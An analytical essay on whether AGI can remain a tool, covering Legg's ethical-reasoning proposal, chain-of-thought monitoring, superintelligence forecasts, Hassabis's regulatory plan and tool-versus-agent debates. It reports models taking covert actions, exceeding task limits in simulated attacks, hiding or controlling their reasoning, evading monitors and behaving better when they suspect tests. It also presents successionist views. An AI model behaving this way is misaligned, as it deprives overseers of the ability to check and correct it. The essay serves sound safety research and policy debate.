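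Legg's proposal is easier to defend if the loop is a separate program built around a language model. The program could prompt one copy of the model for a plan, have a fresh copy check the plan against the principles, and block it if it failed. The check would happen whether or not the first copy was disposed to act ethically. A reviewer that reasons carefully about consequences should also be harder to fool than a simple filter, and it could enforce firm rules as well as weigh outcomes. But it is still uncertain whether the reviewer would act on the principles or just be able to state them.

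### Models trained to reason from written rules

The experiment closest to Legg's idea used two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, one of the researchers explained that they wrote a specification of half a page to a page, with principles such as not lying or deceiving, and trained the models to reason from it. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as hiding information from the user. The Decoder reports that the rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

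This supports Legg's proposal, because the tests covered more than 180 environments and went well beyond the situations used in training. But the models sometimes cited the rules correctly and broke them anyway, or misquoted them to justify their actions. At o3's improved rate, an agent would still act covertly about four times in 1,000 similar situations.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gap in a much more capable system. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on third parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often identified the task's limits in its written reasoning but exceeded them anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

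It did so much less often when the researchers said that anything not listed was out of bounds. So part of the problem was an unclear instruction, which fits Legg's view that people must clearly specify what they want. But nobody can list everything an ethical agent should avoid, which is why Legg wants the agent to reason about ethics.

### Testing moral competence

Legg told Patel that people should question a system closely about ethics until they are sure its understanding is robust. He also wants evidence that it follows its principles at least as well as a group of human experts would. A list of moral questions with approved answers wouldn't be enough, because the system may have seen similar questions in training.

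Changing one detail at a time would be better. In the battery example, moving the laboratory to another town shouldn't affect the answer, but closing the footpath should, and so should replacing the passers-by with technicians who have gas masks and have agreed to the risk. A model that gives the same answer in every version has probably learned the answer without the reasons for it.

A model could still pass this test and then heat the batteries in the yard, so examiners also have to watch what it does, preferably when it doesn't suspect a test. This is difficult with current models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation during 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. They did so in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias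 respostas* (2026). If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its score will overstate how ethically it behaves in real use.

### How far people can trust the written reasoning

Human checks are useful only if the chain of thought shows what actually drives the model's decisions. Legg acknowledged on the podcast that people have to check whether the reasoning accurately reflects what the system is trying to do. He hopes that methods for looking inside the model will help.

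In July 2025 Legg also co-authored a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), with researchers from several competing laboratories. The paper describes reading a model's chain of thought as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch misbehaviour. This could work because a standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes, so on hard tasks it has to write down the intermediate steps of its reasoning, much as people use paper for long division.

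On easier tasks, the model may not need its written reasoning, which can be misleading. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies and concludes that written reasoning often differs from the hidden computation behind the answer.

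Counting mentions may be too strict a test, however. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. Exame reports that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures.

Patel asked whether rewarding a model when it seems to follow the principles could also train it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement has some dangers and said checking the reasoning itself was more robust. But this only works if developers are careful about how they use what they find. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* explains that training a model not to write problematic reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Earlier studies disagreed about how much reinforcement learning harms monitoring. If the safety officer's objections became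 training data, the battery agent might learn to leave the footpath out of its written reasoning.

Until recently, models had little control over their chains of thought. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported that OpenAI and several universities had asked 13 models to alter their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

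OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's "monitorability has decreased". Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The decrease is still a problem for Legg's proposal, because people are less able to check why the model behaves as it does, even if it behaves better.

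Access to the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. AISI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many records the comparison covered. The monitor may have accepted the agent's justifications, though in other researchers' tests access to the reasoning helped. AISI also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would be a problem for a loop in which one copy reviews another.

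Safety researchers at Google DeepMind worry about losing this kind of access. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, a 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan call the chain of thought a window into an AI's reasoning, which people can monitor for scheming and deception, and argue that "we must strive to keep that window open". Shah is the laboratory's head of AGI alignment and safety, according to 80,000 Hours, and Legg announced in his 2023 talk that Dragan would lead its new safety team.

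This may conflict with making models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they do write. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

Changes in design could have the same effect. Astra can go over a problem several times internally before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take this technique further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning. According to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to "withhold scaling" if monitoring deteriorated beyond "a certain level", but without a published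 threshold, outsiders can't tell when the promise applies.

Legg hopes his approach will scale, since a more intelligent system could apply its extra intelligence to ethics too. However, a post introducing *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that human monitoring of a system's reasoning might not scale to superintelligence, even if the system still reasons in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends using such monitoring as one of several layers of protection. This is compatible with Legg's comments on the podcast, where he also called for testing before release, monitoring afterwards and withdrawing systems that fail too often.

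### Which ethics to specify

Legg told Patel that choosing the system's values is a problem for society and ethicists, not a technical one. In his talk he said specifying them "isn't too hard" if people want fairly normal human values, because the model will already have learned what those are. By 2025 he was putting more emphasis on disagreement, telling Fry that there is no single human ethics and that a system would have to understand how norms differ between places.

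Understanding how norms differ doesn't settle which ones to follow. If local custom lets a husband decide whether his wife has an operation, an AI medical assistant could follow the custom and ask him, or put the patient's consent first and ask her. Better reasoning can clarify the conflict, but someone still has to decide which principle takes priority.

Legg replies that an AGI's ethics doesn't have to be optimal, only much better than the behaviour that pessimists about AGI fear. That standard is probably enough to rule out the worst outcomes, since almost every moral tradition condemns poisoning passers-by. It helps much less with abortion, animal experiments or war, where people can agree about the facts and still disagree about what is right.

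The people who write the principles can also change them. Google dropped its written rule on weapons in 2025, and a specification inside a model may be just as easy to edit.

### A system that can refuse

An agent of the kind Legg describes would not fit easily with the idea of AGI as a tool that Hassabis and Manyika discussed, because it could refuse to use the yard and offer to rent the extra chambers instead. Most people would probably want it to do so, and current models already refuse some requests. But an agent that can refuse isn't a tool in the ordinary sense, as a microscope is.

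The agent could still be close to a tool if the ethical review only ruled out unacceptable plans. The head of the laboratory would choose the goal, and the agent would look for an acceptable way to reach it. However, Legg describes an agent that carries out the *most* ethical action available. If he means this literally, the agent might abandon the batteries to work on malaria because that would save more lives, or report the head of the laboratory to the police. Legg probably doesn't intend this, but he doesn't explain in his proposal how much weight the agent should give to its user's request.

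People also need a way to overrule a mistaken refusal. A hospital's AI assistant might refuse to help with an unusually large dose that a patient urgently needs. Companies can already adjust how readily their models refuse, and OpenAI can make Astra more cautious with users it flags as potentially high risk.

But if a company can adjust its model's refusals, a powerful customer can demand that it remove them. A version of Gemini that refused to choose human targets would have given Alex Turner more protection than Google's contract with the Pentagon did, as long as Google couldn't or wouldn't turn the refusal off. If nobody could turn it off, people couldn't overrule the system if its ethics were wrong.

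## Superintelligence and the place of humans

Legg doesn't expect progress to stop at AGI. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible and answered "absolutely not". It is fairly easy to imagine people directing a machine about as capable as they are, but much harder if the machine is far more capable, so the goal of superintelligence is a severe test of the idea of AI as a tool.

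### Legg's comparison of a brain and a data centre

Legg's argument starts from physics. He calls the brain a mobile processor, and compares it with what engineers can put in a building:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Signals per second on one channel | About 100 | 10 billion | 100 million |
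| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Although the data centre is much larger than a brain, signals can cross it faster. A signal takes about five thousandths of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain, whereas light crosses a 300-metre building in a millionth of a second. Real networks are slower than this because signals pass through switches, but they are still much faster than the brain.

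These figures make it hard to believe that the brain is the best thinking machine physics allows, but they don't show that anyone knows how to turn the extra power into intelligence. Data centres already use far more power than a brain, and the models they run still make mistakes a child wouldn't. Legg's argument therefore gives much better support for the possibility of superintelligence than for any prediction of when it will arrive.

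### From AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats the subject at much greater length. Its co-authors include Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised the theoretical agent AIXI. The paper sets a very high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem, and do so at least ten times as fast. It would have to do this in virtually every field, so a specialised system such as AlphaFold would not qualify. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and use it to solve the problem.

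Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all happen at once. Developers could run AGI on more computing power, or invent a better kind of AI. Large groups of AGIs could work together, or AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. Digital systems have advantages over people on all these routes. For example, a human expert takes decades to train, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI along with everything it remembers.

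They estimate that each year computing hardware gets 1.5 times cheaper, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each calculation. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to ten. If that growth continued for ten years, developers would have ten billion times as much effective computing power. For every copy of a present-day system they can run now, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if spending stopped growing, they think costs would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in a decade.

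These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues caution that the trends could end, for example if research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up. They also say an ASI would not be all-powerful and might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

They considered defining superintelligence as the point at which adding people to the system no longer improved its results, but decided against it, partly because it is easy to misread. They write that even if people could add nothing to the thinking, it would still take people to get the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. In this minimal version of the tool framing, people do none of the work but still decide what it is for.

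That would be difficult in practice. If an ASI did in one year what 20,000 experts would do in ten, it would produce 200,000 person-years of work. Each member of a 20-person board would be responsible for 10,000 person-years of that work. The board would have to rely on other AI systems to check it and identify which decisions mattered.

Ministers and shareholders already direct organisations that know far more than they do, with help from auditors, courts and competitors. But human auditors are roughly as capable as the people they audit. With superintelligence, machines would have to do the auditing, and people could stay in charge only if they had good reason to trust those machines. Describing AGI as a tool would therefore depend on first establishing that trust.

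Genewein and colleagues do not address how "thriving humans fit into the picture" of a world of advanced AI societies, though they call this one of the more important and difficult questions. A technical paper can leave the question out, but Google DeepMind needs to answer it because it promises a tool for humanity.

### When the founders expect AGI

Legg's forecast has hardly moved in 15 years. He gave 2028 as his average estimate for human-level AGI on his blog in 2011, and a similar date when he spoke to Patel in 2023. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, CNA reported. He also said it was premature to declare that AGI had already arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done.

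Hassabis shortened his AGI timeline considerably during 2026. Early in the year he thought AGI was three to five years away, or roughly 2029 to 2031. By October he expected it within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told Mint.

Legg's forecast is only for minimal AGI, and he told Fry that full AGI might take another three to six years. Hassabis means something close to full AGI, so he now expects it sooner than Legg does. Both men know far more than most forecasters about what their laboratory can build, but they have also spent their careers on this goal and have reasons to think it is close. Legg has been impressively consistent, though it won't prove much if AGI fails to arrive by 2028, since he gave it even odds of arriving by then.

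### Hassabis's July 2026 essay

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis set out what he wanted governments to do before AGI arrives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described the essay as a personal manifesto. In the essay, Hassabis compares AGI to electricity or fire rather than the internet, and says people will look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity". He had used that phrase in May, and The Decoder called it widely debated.

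He also predicts that AGI's impact will be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". *The Guardian* had already put a version of this claim in a headline in August 2025. The economics writer Noah Smith calculated the growth it would imply in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. American living standards rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1970. Ten times that effect in a tenth of the time would be a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of 48% a year. If AGI only produced the same fivefold rise in ten years, growth would still be about 17.5% a year, far beyond anything a large economy has sustained.

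The slogan shows how large Hassabis thinks the change will be, and most of the essay is consistent with this, though he probably didn't intend the slogan as an economic forecast. He warns that developers will need strong safeguards to "maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". He says that progress is outpacing people's understanding of the technology, and that companies and countries are in an extremely intense race. He waits until near the end to call AGI potentially "the ultimate tool for advancing science and medicine".

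A nuclear reactor is dangerous but is still a tool, because it can't take control even when its engineers lose control of it. Hassabis's warning about self-improving agents, by contrast, makes sense only if AGI could act in ways that its users didn't choose. In the essay, AGI will be a tool only if people manage to make it one, and he says that they aren't currently giving themselves enough time to do it.

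His remedy is a new US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The industry would probably supply most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, as well as for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Smaller models from universities and start-ups would be exempt.

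At first, companies would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body could tighten the rules if the danger grew, and even coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

### Does the remedy match the stakes?

Several critics thought the inspections Hassabis proposed were inadequate for the danger he had described. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that Hassabis had acknowledged the race, but complained that there was no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. He was also annoyed by the remark that "even the experts disagree", because he thinks they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance,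 called the proposal "far too little too late" and wanted an international treaty to halt the creation of superintelligence. Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI company Conjecture, also wanted a prohibition, and objected to giving the industry regulatory power.

Soares's first complaint is a little unfair. Under the mandatory version, a company couldn't deploy a model in the United States if it failed the tests, and Hassabis does mention a slowdown. But he doesn't say what result would trigger one, who would decide, or how anyone would enforce it. Scher doubts that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown.

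Eli Tyre asked whether the rules would cover a model that a company used only internally to develop more powerful AI. The essay ties testing to release, but self-improvement happens inside the laboratory. A company could use a new model for six months to design its successor, which is the kind of work that worries Hassabis most, and only then submit the first model for review, a month before selling it.

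He suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, but that also looks slow given his own estimate of the speed of change. If AGI brought ten times the change of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time, three months would bring as much change, on average, as 25 years did then.

Supporters judged the proposal by what it would add to existing rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed it and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that outsiders should test AI systems and use the results to inform policy. Mowshowitz thought it was clearly an improvement, partly because it would give governments the option of a slowdown, but he also called it "the least you could do". He agreed with the forecaster Peter Wildeford that an industry-funded regulator might come to serve the industry and could not replace full government action. Others thought the proposal went too far, including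 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, who argued that existing laws were enough.

The supporters are right that a testing body would be useful however likely a catastrophe is, since governments can't respond to dangers they haven't detected. It could also build the expertise that a treaty would need. But the critics are right that a testing body wouldn't be enough if Hassabis's own description of the stakes is accurate. Extending the tests to models that companies use internally would answer much of Tyre's objection without the worldwide ban that Scher and Leahy want.

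Mowshowitz also criticised Hassabis for not naming the worst risk, human extinction. Hassabis and Legg both acknowledged it in 2023, when they signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Fortune (2025), a 145-page safety paper that Legg co-wrote in 2025 also gives the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm, but doesn't specify how AGI might cause it. Leaving the risk out of the July essay may have made the essay more persuasive to politicians, but it also made a standards body look more adequate.

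### Page and Sutton on machines as successors

Some people close to the laboratory have not regarded the replacement of humanity as a catastrophe. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind in 2014. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing Page argue with Elon Musk at a party in California. Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried about what would happen to people, Page accused him of being "speciesist" for treating other forms of life as inferior only because they were made of silicon. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk tells a similar story, in which Musk replies that he is pro-human. The accounts come from Musk and people who know him, so Page might describe the conversation differently.

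Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who used to work at DeepMind, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. In 2025, he told Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no single authority can make humanity act together, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. He thinks people can choose to see the new minds as their offspring and be proud of them.

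Hassabis's standards body is an attempt to prove the first part of this argument wrong, at least long enough to keep AI safe. The last part is also open to doubt. The cleverest people rarely run governments, because power also depends on law, money and loyalty. Sutton could reply that the gap between people and superintelligence would be closer to the gap between chimpanzees and people, and chimpanzees don't run anything that people care about. Even if he is right about what will happen, that doesn't show it would be good. Parents are usually happy for their children to outlive them, but would object if their children forced them out of their home.

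Page's charge of prejudice is philosophically stronger. If a machine could suffer and hope as people do, the fact that it was made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its interests. But humanists can accept that machines might matter morally and still object to replacing people who are already alive and haven't agreed to it, just as they would object to one nation replacing another. Successionists also have to be confident that the machines would be conscious. If they weren't, the universe could be full of discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Legg regards machine consciousness as an open question, so it would be reckless to stake humanity's future on the answer.

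The possibility of conscious machines also creates a problem for describing AGI as a tool. People could wrong a conscious being, unlike a microscope, by treating it only as an instrument. Hassabis's description avoids this problem only if AGI has no interests of its own, and he can't yet know whether it will have any.

### What Hassabis and Legg have said about being replaced

Hassabis and Legg have both treated human extinction as a danger. According to a 2023 report in *The New York Times*, Musk told Hassabis in 2012 that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge, and Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, Legg was asked how likely it was that human-level AI would soon lead to extinction. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he said, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His answer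 covers almost the same range as the disagreement Soares accused Hassabis of glossing over.

They have been less clear about a gradual or voluntary succession. In the July essay, Hassabis wants to shape AGI "for the benefit of all humanity", which is a humanist aim, but he doesn't discuss the view that AI ought to succeed us. He asks "how might even the human condition itself change" and says technologists shouldn't answer this alone. That is a fair position for a scientist, but it leaves open whether he would accept a future in which people willingly handed most decisions to machines, or merged with them, as Sutton thinks they might.

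Legg hopes to build AGI that reasons well about ethics, possibly better than people do. If such a system concluded that humans should give up control, he would also need to say whether people could refuse and on what grounds. He thinks great machine capability is good only if people flourish, which suggests that they could refuse. But people can flourish without being in charge, as children often do, so this standard doesn't guarantee that AGI would remain a tool.

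### The DeepMind Institute and societies of agents

Google DeepMind now has a place to discuss such questions in the DeepMind Institute, which it launched on 16 September 2026. According to Constantin, the directors write in their introductory essay that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect developers to close those gaps soon. They also name loss of control over self-improving systems as a concern. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes the directors as saying that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus and warning that the contributors "will not always agree". The institute describes its essays as conversation starters and says readers shouldn't take them as Google's official view.

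*Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), one of the first essays, argues that avoiding disaster isn't enough and that people have to decide which transformations they want from AGI. Cave, who directs a research centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to recommend a utopianism of "humility and hope". Like the tool framing, this view puts people in charge of the goal, but it treats choosing the goal as a large political task rather than something a user does before using the tool.

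Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, move much further from the idea of a single instrument. They argue that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can, rather than arrive as one general-purpose mind. They point out that earlier major changes in the history of life, such as the evolution of multicellular bodies, were also social. People would have to learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" a network of agents and other people.

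Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary combination of models, memories and tools. They attribute much of a network's intelligence to the rules and procedures that connect its members, and say its performance doesn't depend directly on whether a person or an AI fills a particular role. A well-organised group of weaker models can often beat a stronger model working alone.

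Legg has taken up part of this idea. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economic transformation depends on when agents can coordinate well enough, not only on how skilled each agent is. *From AGI to ASI* also lists large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence.

Manyika, who co-wrote the essay on societies of agents, also asked Hassabis whether AI was a tool or a collaborator. Neither word fits a society very well. A biologist uses AlphaFold from the outside, but she would live and work inside a network of agents, which might review her grant application, order her chemicals and negotiate her rent with her landlord's agent. Each agent could be following somebody's instructions even though nobody had chosen what the network did as a whole, just as nobody chooses a traffic jam.

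Bratton and colleagues recognise that people would have to govern such a network. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, thinks a named person should be responsible for every system of agents, whether people or AIs fill the roles in it. This is a sensible rule for a hospital or a bank, where an executive can change the permissions or shut the system down. It doesn't work as well for the larger network, because the biologist, her suppliers and her landlord would each control only their own agents.

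## What the cases show about tools and agents

Google DeepMind has built narrow agents and tools that contain a general model. The tokamak controller acts on its own but can only shape plasma. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, a general model, but the user decides what to do with the result. Legg's ethical AGI, in the last row below, is still a proposal.

| System | Narrow or general | Who sets the goal | Who acts on the output | How people check it | Who has benefited so far |
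|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | The biologist | The biologist | Blind tests and laboratory experiments | Researchers worldwide, for free |
| Weather models | Narrow | Forecasters | Forecasters and the public | The weather, within days | Forecasters and people in the places they warn |
| IsoDDE | Narrow | Isomorphic's chemists | The same chemists | The company's own tests | Isomorphic and its partners; no patients yet |
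| GNoME | Narrow | Materials researchers | Chemists, if they can make the crystal | Physics calculations and some laboratory work | Some researchers; few practical uses |
| Tokamak controller | Narrow | Physicists | The controller | Measurements of the plasma | Fusion researchers |
| Data-centre cooling | Narrow | Google's operators | Operators at first, later the system | Energy meters | Mainly Google |
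| AlphaEvolve | General model | The user, through a scoring rule | The user | Code that scores each program | Google, mathematicians and cloud customers |
| AI co-mathematician | General model | The user, who approves each goal | The user | AI reviewers, then mathematicians | A few mathematicians |
| Co-Scientist | General model | The scientist | The scientist | AI debates, then experiments | Researchers with access |
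| SIMA 2 | General model trained to act in virtual worlds | The user or another Gemini model | SIMA 2 | Game data, human judges and another Gemini model | Google DeepMind's researchers |
| Gemini 4 Argon agents | General model | Users and Google's engineers | Often the agents | Monitoring programs, tests and audits | Google and its customers |
| Legg's ethical AGI | General | The user, within ethical limits | The AGI | Questioning and review of its reasoning | Nobody yet |

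### The best evidence comes from narrow tools

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from AlphaFold and the weather models, which are among the most tool-like and least general systems in the table. Outsiders tested both against facts that Google DeepMind didn't control, and many people outside the company use the results. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said three million researchers use AlphaFold. He also described work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, whose researchers could take the protein structures as given and go straight to looking for drugs. He said "there should be 20 AlphaFolds" and admitted that the field has too few successes of this kind.

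Being narrow and tool-like isn't enough to make a system useful. GNoME is both, but chemists have found little use for the crystals it predicted. With AlphaFold and the weather models, people could also compare the predictions with reality, and biologists and forecasters already wanted the answers. AlphaEvolve has the best record of the general systems largely because its users can likewise test the programs it finds by running them. Narrow systems may therefore look better partly because they happened to be the first applied to problems with good tests.

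The comparison is also a little unfair, because the general systems have had years less than AlphaFold to produce results. None of these systems is AGI, so their record can't show whether AGI would remain a tool, a question people were debating before most of these systems existed.

### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for tool AI. He criticised the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that an AGI would have to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

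Karnofsky divided the work of such a program into two steps. The program first calculates which action would best achieve some objective, such as arriving early. A tool then explains that action and the alternatives to a person, while an agent carries the action out. His argument depends on the premises that programmers can separate the steps and that a program built only to report has no reason to trick anyone. If both are true, people could have the intelligence of an AGI without letting it act. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering that comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. If it only reported the plans, people could reject the first.

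AlphaEvolve fits Karnofsky's description of a tool quite well, because the user can discard any program it finds. This shows that a general model can work as a tool, at least at today's level of ability. But the arrangement is fragile because it depends on Karnofsky's separation between finding an answer and acting on it, and a programmer who can leave out the second step can easily put it back.

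Karnofsky thought that Legg seemed to be picturing something like a tool AGI when he commented on an earlier essay. Legg now defines AGI as an artificial agent.

In that earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals. It has to decide what information to gather and which methods to try, and a very capable one would have to search powerfully for good answers. He assumes that this search is dangerous in itself unless the AI shares people's values, even if it produces only advice.

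In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky focused on the step in which the program explains its plan. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. The designers could reward the program for explanations that people understand and accept, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on the listener, and a false but persuasive explanation might score better than a true one that confused people. Yudkowsky also listed Hassabis among the AI researchers who didn't regard tool AI as the obvious solution.

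Co-Scientist has a mild version of this problem, because language models judge which of its hypotheses win. There is no sign that it deceives scientists, and they can test its ideas in the laboratory. But a far more capable system, selected in the same way, might produce false arguments that no scientist could detect, and could do great harm without taking any action itself.

One of Yudkowsky's examples has turned out better than he expected. He imagined an AI recommending a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and said people couldn't verify that the protein would fold as the AI claimed. Biologists have since checked many of AlphaFold's predictions by experiment. They could trust the system without following its reasoning because they could test its predictions. Testing works much less well for a plan that people can carry out only once, such as an economic reform.

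### Drexler's services

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were both discussing a single system with very broad abilities. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions that starting point. He points out that researchers usually picture superintelligence as a rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposes instead a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do every task people wanted done, without any one system having a goal of its own.

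The argument has two main premises. AI development must keep producing systems for particular tasks, and people must be able to combine those systems without creating an agent that directs them all. IsoDDE supports the first premise, since chemists combine the answers from its separate models, none of which needs to have curing cancer as a goal.

Isomorphic's plans cast some doubt on the second premise, since the company is adding agents that reason about biology across these models. Such an agent could take over the chemists' job of deciding which question to ask next. It might still have a limited task and budget, as Drexler would want. But companies have a reason to automate the valuable work of coordinating the services, and an agent that coordinated enough of them would look a lot like the single system he hoped to avoid.

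### Why competition favours agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects companies to automate such decisions almost everywhere. His economic argument begins with people slowing machines down. If a person takes up half of a trading system's decision time, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. A competitor that removes the person avoids this limit. People may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, the human partner once improved the result, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

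Google's data-centre cooling system went from tool to agent when it began changing settings itself instead of only recommending them. The change required no scientific breakthrough. Karnofsky foresaw that a race might push people to build agents, but he thought the right response was security to prevent reckless launches. Such security doesn't help much with a change this gradual and sensible.

By the same arithmetic, removing human approval barely speeds up slow work. If a biologist takes an hour to approve an experiment that runs for a week, removing her would save one hour in 169, or about 0.6%. Most of medicine is similarly slow. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect agents in trading, cyber defence and data centres, but a weak reason to let one run a drug programme without human approval. The exception would be a simulator good enough to replace most experiments, which Hassabis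 hopes to build.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem, given enough data to learn when acting helps. But his definition of "action" includes paying attention to one part of an input over another. By that standard even AlphaFold 2 has a little agency, though it can't order chemicals or spend money. His argument is a good case for letting systems choose their own calculations, but it doesn't show that they also need access to laboratories and bank accounts.

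His best point against a strict division is that advice has effects too. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that traffic changes, sometimes for the worse.

### Scientist AI and Aguirre's limits

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues think much of the scientific benefit is possible without agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain data, use them to answer questions, and give a probability for each answer. The proposal assumes that a system can understand the world without having goals in it, and that developers can prevent such goals from emerging by accident.

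One proposal is to give the system a training objective that doesn't depend on how the real world responds to its answers. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions, such as where a share price would go if nobody ever saw the forecast. The system would then gain nothing from a forecast that made itself come true.

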